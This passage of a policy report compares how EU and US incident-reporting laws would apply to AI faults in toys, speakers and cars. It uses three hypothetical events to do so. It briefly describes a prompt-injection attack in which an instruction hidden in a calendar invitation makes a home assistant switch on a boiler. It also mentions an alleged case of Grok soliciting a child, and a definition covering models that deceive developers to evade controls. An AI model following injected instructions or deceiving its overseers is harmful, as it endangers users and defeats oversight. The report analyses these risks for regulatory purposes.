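Rented models create another problem, which the master file would solve only if the provider also promised long support. If a new version fails the tests in a change plan, the maker keeps the old one. A toy company that rents its model can do this only until the provider retires the old version. It would then have to let the bear stop talking, release the model that failed, or quickly find another.

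Groups representing doctors and other healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety of generative AI devices, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The argument is stronger for household products, since a parent is less likely than a hospital to find a fault in a model.

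### The cost of review

An authority that reviewed every model change in AI toys would have a lot of work. Campaigners found roughly 50 such toys on Amazon, and if each changed models three times a year, the authority would have 150 changes to review a year, nearly as many as the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Approving one plan for each toy would reduce this to about 50 reviews in the first year and fewer later, provided that most changes stayed within the plans.

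The maker of a $99 bear also can't afford as much testing as the maker of a device that helps to diagnose lung disease, and most of the bear's conversations carry less risk. Companies could more cheaply file their plans and test results without waiting for approval, while an authority inspected a sample. China already requires filings for routine car updates. The FDA is considering a similar range of requirements for generative AI devices, from having the maker keep records to requiring authorisation before each change.

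The FDA is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics considers this the most important idea in the paper. Lenz is sceptical because the FDA has suggested such a trade before but has been reluctant to make it. Evidence from MAUDE suggests that the trade's value would depend on the kind of monitoring. Waiting for injury reports would miss many wrong answers, while regularly repeating the original tests could detect a decline even if nobody complained.

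### When health advice makes a product a medical device

None of these duties applies to an ordinary smart speaker, even if its owner asks it about chest pain every day. American law excludes software from the definition of a medical device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA also chooses not to regulate most low-risk wellness products, and in January 2026 it revised that policy to give makers of wearable devices more freedom.

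Another exclusion covers some software for health professionals. According to Arnold & Porter, two factors in updated guidance from January 2026 are whether the software supports a professional's judgement and whether the professional can check the basis for its recommendation. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* describes the guidance as a relaxation of oversight. The reasoning is hard to apply to a speaker, because most people at home can't check medical advice.

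The next table shows how the line might fall for four products that could all use the same model. The entries are interpretations.

| Product | Medical device? | FDA review of a model swap |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker that suggests a bedtime routine | No | None |
| Speaker that answers any question, including medical ones | Probably not, if its maker does not promote it for medical use | None |
| Software that gives doctors advice they can check | Often not | Usually none |
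| App that tells patients whether they need emergency care | Very probably | New submission, unless an authorised plan covers the swap |

The August paper does not settle the second case. Covington notes that the FDA acknowledges the spread of generative AI in healthcare but does not say which functions count as devices. The FDA also left open whether its ideas would need new legislation. It received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, whose *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asked the FDA not to apply the word "device" to tools outside the legal definition. Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years.

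Few products have tested the boundary so far. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way". But IntuitionLabs' *Predetermined Change Control Plan* lists UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as the first device with a language model that deals directly with patients. Both could be right if UpDoc was not yet on sale by then.

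A consumer product could come close to counting as a medical device because of how its maker presents it. For example, a mode like Grok's "Doctor" in an American car might suggest that the maker intended the assistant to give medical advice. A disclaimer would help the maker's case, but the FDA can also consider how the product is designed. A system prompt that told the assistant to diagnose the driver would be strong evidence that the maker intended a medical use.

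Replacing the model is a harder case. Suppose a speaker's old model gave general information about chest pain and advised people to call a doctor. The new model asks several questions and then tells the owner that the pain is only indigestion. The FDA recognises that a conversation can become more directive as it goes on, and the new model's advice is clearly more medical. But the company has not changed its advertising or its instructions to the model, and may not know that the advice has changed. If the FDA looked only at what the company intended, the speaker would still count as an ordinary household product.

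## One incident, many reporting systems: who would have to be told

Suppose the speaker was wrong about the indigestion and the owner had a heart attack. The speaker's maker might have to tell a product-safety authority in the EU and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in the United States. It could do so only if it heard about the conversation.

Three events show how differently reporting laws treat faults in AI:

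- **The car conversation.** Grok allegedly asks a boy for nude pictures, as in Toronto. Canada's laws are outside this comparison, so suppose that the same thing happens in an EU country and in the United States.
- **The boiler attack.** A stranger hides an instruction in a calendar invitation, and a home assistant turns on the victim's boiler. Researchers have done this in their own homes, but here the victim is real.
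- **The silent update.** A company changes the model behind a speaker without announcing it, and the rate of dangerous advice doubles. Nobody knows of an injury.

### The duties side by side

| System | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Is the report public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider of the system | Usually a national authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the widest harms | No |
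| AI Act, most powerful models | Model provider | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | No |
| General Product Safety Regulation, accidents | Manufacturer | National authority | Without undue delay | No, though a later safety alert may be |
| General Product Safety Regulation, dangerous products | Manufacturer | National authorities and consumers | Immediately | The warning to consumers is |
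| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer | National cybersecurity team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | No, but the maker must tell affected users |
| CPSC | Maker, importer, distributor or retailer | CPSC | 24 hours | Usually not before a recall |
| US crash-reporting order | Makers and operators of cars with certain driving systems | NHTSA | 5 days for serious crashes | Yes, with deletions |
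| Federal Trade Commission | Nobody, unless it asks | – | – | – |
| California's frontier-model law | Developers of the largest models | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | No, only yearly summaries |

The next table applies these duties to the three events. The entries are interpretations.

| System | Car conversation | Boiler attack | Silent update |
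|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | No | Normally no | No |
| AI Act, most powerful models | No | Only if serious harm followed | No |
| General Product Safety Regulation | No | If someone is badly hurt, or the maker has reason to think the product dangerous | Yes, if the maker has reason to think the product dangerous |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No | Probably yes | No |
| CPSC | No | Perhaps | Perhaps, if the maker knows |
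| US crash-reporting order | No | No | No |
| California's frontier-model law | No | No | No |

No company would have to report the car conversation to anyone.

### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system to report any serious incident, which is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
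- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The two-day deadline applies to disrupted infrastructure and to "widespread infringements", which cover illegal conduct harming people in several member states. A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

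The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts harm to health as serious if, for example, it puts somebody in hospital or causes a psychological illness that impairs daily life. One upsetting remark from a chatbot would rarely do either. Wrong advice can count as an indirect cause, since the guidance includes software that misreads a scan and leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. Advice to mix bleach and vinegar could therefore qualify if it put someone in hospital.

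The silent update fails a different part of the definition, the requirement of serious harm. The Commission lists "significant drops in accuracy" as an example of an incident or malfunction, but a provider has to report such a drop only after it has led, or probably led, to that harm.

A speaker is not normally high-risk, and the guidance excludes AI built into cars because vehicle laws cover them. Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, but it covers almost nothing until the postponed high-risk rules start. Toys are included, but the high-risk rules for them don't start until August 2028.

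The European Union's 2026 amendments also changed who receives some of the reports. If one company made both the model and the system, it will report to the AI Office. This does not apply to AI related to products under certain EU laws, including those on toys and radio equipment, so a company that makes a high-risk toy or wireless speaker would still report to a national authority, even if it trained the model itself.

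An organisation that uses a high-risk AI system at work must tell the provider about a serious incident immediately, which the Commission interprets as within 24 hours. People who use AI privately have no such duty, and it would be unreasonable to impose one, so the maker of a toy has to rely on parents choosing to complain.

Article 73 also says that, after a serious incident, the provider must not investigate by altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause, unless it has told the authorities first. The Commission's examples include software updates, new configurations and edited logs. This rule could delay the quick repairs that hosted models allow. A company could preserve the evidence and still act quickly by saving the old configuration and sending the authority a short message before it makes the repair.

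Companies that train the most powerful models already have a separate reporting duty. EU law treats a model and a product built on it as two objects, and different companies may be responsible for them, as Nannini and colleagues explain. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the model's provider must track and report serious incidents, and the Commission has published a form for this. The duty normally applies if training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

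This duty applies whether or not the product is high-risk, so it could cover a speaker's hosted model today. But it applies only if there is serious harm and the model provider learns of it.

### Accidents and dangerous products in the EU

The General Product Safety Regulation is more useful for an ordinary speaker. A manufacturer that learns of an accident involving its product must notify the authorities through the EU's Safety Business Gateway website. An accident counts if it causes a death or a serious effect, permanent or temporary, on someone's health and safety. The notice must give the product's type and identification number, and the circumstances of the accident if the manufacturer knows them, but it need not name the AI model.

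The same regulation imposes a second duty that applies even if no one has been injured. If a manufacturer has reason to believe that its product is dangerous, it must immediately correct the problem, warn consumers and inform the authorities. Of the European rules, this one fits the silent update best.

Its weakness is that it depends on what the manufacturer knows. A company would have to act if it tested its speaker before and after the change and saw the rate of dangerous advice double, but without those tests it might not know about the increase. The regulation limits this problem by making manufacturers investigate safety complaints and keep a register of them, but complaints about a rare fault arrive slowly, as they did in the invented fleet.

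### The 24-hour rule for attacks

The Cyber Resilience Act has the strictest deadlines of the European laws. Its reporting duties began on September 11, 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), more than a year before the rest of the Act's requirements. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, and a full notification within 72 hours, according to DLA Piper's *Preparing for the Cyber Resilience Act's September 2026 reporting obligations* (2026). The final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available for a vulnerability, or one month after the full notification for an incident.

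Manufacturers file all of this through one website, described in ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. The site opened on the day the reporting duty began, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026), so companies had little chance to practise.

The law firm Freshfields explains the two triggers. A vulnerability is "actively exploited" if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. An incident is severe if it affects, or could affect, the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it could let malicious code run.

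The boiler attack probably meets the first definition, if a model's tendency to follow hidden instructions counts as a vulnerability. The weakness was on Google's servers, but that would not exempt the company, since the Act treats a manufacturer's own remote processing as part of the product. It is less certain that the duty covers a toy whose manufacturer rents the model. Remote processing counts if the manufacturer designed it or was responsible for its development, and a general-purpose model from another company may not meet that test.

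The silent update would not trigger these duties, because it involves no attack, and bad advice does not expose data or run malicious code. A maker could therefore have to report within 24 hours that a stranger had switched on one boiler, but have no duty under the same Act to report an update that gave thousands of people dangerous advice. This gap follows from the Act's focus on security, but it means the fastest European system covers only one of the three events.

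### What the CPSC can reach

The CPSC is responsible for the safety of thousands of types of consumer products in the United States. Under Section 15 of the Consumer Product Safety Act, a company must report to the agency within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. If the information is unclear, the company can first spend up to ten working days investigating. Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls and Recent Enforcement Actions* explains that the agency, which is tiny by federal standards, uses the safety data companies submit in these reports.

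The duty to report does not depend on an injury, so it could apply to the silent update. It also covers distributors and retailers, who may hear from customers before the maker does. The law normally keeps these reports confidential until there is a recall or a similar remedy. Consumers can file their own reports on SaferProducts.gov. The CPSC sends these to the company for comment and then publishes most of them.

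The CPSC's authority over software is less clear. The law defines a consumer product as an "article, or component part thereof", and does not mention software. But the agency has dealt with software inside devices. In 2014 Nest Labs recalled about 440,000 smoke alarms because a feature that let people silence them with a wave could delay a real alarm. Nest switched the feature off remotely. A language model that runs on a speaker would probably be a component too. A model on another company's server is harder to classify, and an app without any device might not be an "article".

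The kind of harm limits the CPSC more firmly. The law defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. A talking bear that tells a child where to find matches fits this definition reasonably well, because the child might get burned. A bear that discusses sexual practices would fit only if the CPSC argued that the conversation could cause a serious mental illness. The agency left privacy and data security out of its 2018 hearing on connected products. The car conversation is outside its authority because the law excludes motor vehicles.

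President Trump fired the CPSC's three Democratic commissioners on May 8, 2025, as Arnold & Porter's *The Ins and Outs of CPSC* (2025) recounts. One of the two remaining commissioners then left, so the commission had only its acting chairman, Peter Feldman, and lacked the quorum it normally needs to act. According to the National Law Review, the commission had delegated almost all its powers to the chairman and staff, except for certain subpoenas, and Feldman expected "no impediment" to its work. The quorum returned on September 8, 2026, when the second of two new commissioners took office, as CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026) announced.

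Staffing has not recovered in the same way. The CPSC had about 545 employees in the 2024 financial year, according to Mondaq, and its budget request for 2026 covered 459, or 16% fewer. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) reports that the 2027 request also covers 459 and would move the agency's functions to the health department. Only Congress can approve that move. The federation and 138 other groups have asked it to refuse.

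Feldman describes the agency's recent enforcement results as record-setting. In CBS News' *A mom pushed for a toy regulation after her baby died*, two former commissioners said the cuts were hurting consumers. Both could be right, because an agency can pursue many clear cases, such as toys with loose batteries, and still lack the people to investigate an unfamiliar one. Deciding whether a chatbot's answers had become more dangerous would take specialists, access to the model and many test conversations.

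### Crashes on American roads

NHTSA's Standing General Order on crash reporting covers cars that drive themselves and cars like Tesla's that steer and control their speed under a driver's supervision. Companies must report certain crashes if the driving system was on at the time or shortly before. Under a June 2025 amendment, they have five days to report serious crashes, such as those in which someone dies or the car hits a pedestrian.

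The car conversation involved no crash, so the order would not apply. The order would also not cover some crashes that an assistant had caused. For example, if a driver who is steering by hand gets into an argument with Grok and hits the car in front, Tesla would not have to report the crash under the order, because the driving system was off. If the system had been on, Tesla might have had to report the crash, but the chatbot would not be the reason.

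Democratic senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal criticised the order in a letter to NHTSA that the Office of Senator Markey (2026) published in June. Several of their complaints would also apply to a reporting system for assistants. One is that companies do not have to disclose how many cars they operate or how far those cars travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate. Another is that the order leaves out dangerous events that do not end in a crash, such as a sudden stop or a near miss with a child.

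The senators also show that the number of crashes counted depends on the time window used. The order counts a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand, whereas Tesla uses five seconds for its own safety statistics. If a driver takes over and crashes 20 seconds later, the crash appears in NHTSA's data but not in Tesla's. With a chatbot, a company would similarly have to decide how long after a distracting conversation a crash still counts.

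NHTSA publishes the reports, but Tesla regularly asks it to withhold details as confidential business information. The senators say no other company does so regularly. NHTSA has described the order as an early-warning system for finding defects, not a way to compare companies. That is a fair description of its purpose, but people outside the agency can't check the withheld details for defects. In January 2026 Markey introduced the AV Safety Data Act, which would require companies to report mileage, unplanned stops and injuries, according to his office's announcement of the letter.

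More reports would also require more staff to read them, but NHTSA's staff fell 30%, from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026).

### The FTC and California

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the broadest authority of the American agencies over what a chatbot says, but it has no general rule requiring companies to report harmful answers. It can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Since 1980 the FTC's position has been that emotional harm alone is not ordinarily enough to make a practice unfair. Deception may be easier to prove, for example if a company advertised a children's mode that did not work.

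The FTC can also demand information. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including xAI, OpenAI and Google's parent company, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, particularly for effects on children. It could use the same power to ask about the car conversation or the silent update, but someone would first have to tell it about the problem. Consumers can complain to the FTC, which shares complaints with other law-enforcement agencies but does not publish them individually.

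California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 1, 2026, does require reports from model developers. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm;
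- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A smart speaker that gave thousands of households bad advice about cleaning products would not qualify, even if more than 50 people were injured, because the injuries would not come from one such incident. The boiler attack would not qualify either, because the attacker misuses the assistant without altering its weights and the developer has not lost control of the model in the sense the law seems to intend.

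The legislators deliberately kept the scope narrow because they were concerned with disasters. The law would also be much harder to enforce if developers had to report every harmful answer. But as a result, the American law aimed most directly at model developers does not cover the faults most likely to occur in homes and cars.

### Records built from the news

The car conversation is in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, although nobody was required to report it to any authority. The monitor's software found news articles about the event, wrote a summary and classified the harm as psychological, reputational and rights-related. The OECD marks this text as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat it as the organisation's official view.

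The entry shows how such a record can make uncertain evidence look certain. CBC had been unable to verify the conversation, and the entry's summary says that Grok "reportedly" asked for the pictures. But the title states the request as a fact, and the explanation of the classification treats the harm as established. The summary and classification also omit the version of Grok in the car, which an engineer would need to know and the journalists probably could not find out.

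The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, relies more on people. Anyone can submit a link to a published account. Editors check it and either add it to an existing incident or create a new one, so twenty articles about one event count as one incident. The editors should catch some mistakes that software would make, but they also depend mainly on what others have published.

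Both records are therefore more likely to include events that make good stories. The mother in Toronto was a former journalist and knew how to describe what had happened, but another parent might have switched the chatbot off and told nobody.

A made-up example shows how badly this can distort the numbers. Suppose that 50 shocking conversations and 50,000 pieces of dull but harmful advice occur in a year. The press reports one in ten of the shocking conversations and one in 10,000 of the dull answers:

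50 × 1/10 = 5
50,000 × 1/10,000 = 5

Each kind of event then has five entries, although one kind is a thousand times more common than the other. Changes in the number of entries over time are misleading too. If journalists become more interested in AI toys after a consumer group's report, the number will rise even if the toys are getting safer.

The databases are still useful for showing that something can happen and for finding similar cases. They also include psychological harm, which most of the legal duties don't cover. They are poor at showing how often things happen, and they would almost certainly miss the silent update, because there would be nothing to write an article about.

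### Complaints in one company, logs in another

When a speaker or toy uses another company's model, the evidence about an incident is usually split between the two companies. The product maker receives the complaints and knows who uses the product. The model provider knows which model version answered and when it changed, and may hold logs of the conversations, but may not know that the product is a toy.

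The laws divide reporting duties awkwardly. Those that could cover the silent update, the General Product Safety Regulation and the American Section 15, apply mainly to companies that make or sell the product, which may see only a few more complaints than usual. The laws that apply directly to model providers, Article 55 of the AI Act and California's Act, require a report only for serious harm or a potential catastrophe. A provider could therefore learn from its own tests that the new version gave more dangerous advice and have no duty under either law to report it.

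Suppose ten toy brands use the same model and each reports one complaint. An official would see ten different product names and ten serial numbers. Neither the accident notice under the General Product Safety Regulation nor the CPSC's reporting rules, which long predate language models, require the model's name, so the reports might contain nothing that links the ten cases.

EU law already makes companies share some information. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must tell whoever makes or maintains that component. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build on their models, and to keep it up to date. Neither rule requires a model provider to warn a toy company before a routine update, or to tell the other brands using its model about a fault that one brand has reported.

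### What a better report could contain

The European Commission has begun to standardise reports. Its draft form for serious incidents aims to "harmonise the information" that providers send, according to the Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commission's guidance on incident reporting*. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* notes that the form has five sections, including one for data about the system. The Commission also wants its approach to match the OECD's common reporting framework, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The OECD's framework has 29 criteria, which suits researchers better than a small toy company handling a parent's complaint.

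A much shorter set of shared fields would solve most of the problem for consumer products:

| Field | Who usually knows | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| What happened and how serious it was | Customer, then product maker | Shows how urgent the case is |
| Product and software version | Product maker | Identifies the devices |
| Model provider and exact model version | Model provider; sometimes the product maker | Connects brands that share a fault |
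| Date of the last change to the model, system prompt, filters or tools | Each company knows its own changes | Shows whether a change came before the harm |
| Number of exchanges in the same period | Either company | Turns a count into a rate |

If the ten toy companies used this form, an official could sort the reports by model version and find the common cause in minutes. The last field would avoid the problem the senators identified with NHTSA's crash data.

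A product maker can complete the form only if the provider cooperates. Providers could return a version number and a reference code with each answer, which the maker could store without keeping the conversation. They could also give notice before a change that might affect safety, and pass on reports of serious faults to every customer that uses the same model. Providers could do all of this without revealing their weights or training data.

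### Cost, privacy and too many reports

A company that sells a few thousand toys can reasonably worry about the cost of reporting, since one event may already require several reports with different forms and deadlines. The Commission accepts that a provider might have to report the same incident under both the AI Act and a product law, and has promised to explain how the duties fit together. Companies would spend less if they could send a shared form to one office that passed it on to the others, although authorities would first have to agree on it.

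Privacy is harder, because the best evidence is often a recording of a child or a conversation about someone's health. Most of the proposed fields contain no personal information. Authorities could ask for the transcript only in serious cases, and with the family's agreement where possible. Companies would still need to be able to match a complaint to its log for some weeks, which conflicts with promises like Tesla's not to link conversations to vehicles. Tesla could let the driver save the last conversation and its reference code with a button.

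Companies may also fear that a report will help someone sue them. According to act legal, the Commission has tried to reassure model providers that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should help a little, but a claimant's lawyer would still want to see the report.

The most serious objection is that authorities could receive more reports than they can read. The Commission gives this as a reason for limiting the AI Act's duty to serious incidents. If the maker of the invented fleet searched its logs and reported every harmful answer, it alone would send 73,000 reports a year, or about 159 for each of the 459 employees in the CPSC's budget request.

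Requiring companies to report changes in the rate of dangerous answers would avoid most of this. A company would file one report when its tests showed, for instance, that dangerous answers about medicines or cleaning products had become twice as common as in the version it had assessed. It would report individual cases only if someone was badly hurt or nearly was. The silent update would then produce one report instead of none or thousands. But a company that never tested its product would have no change to report, so the rule would work only if it also required the tests.
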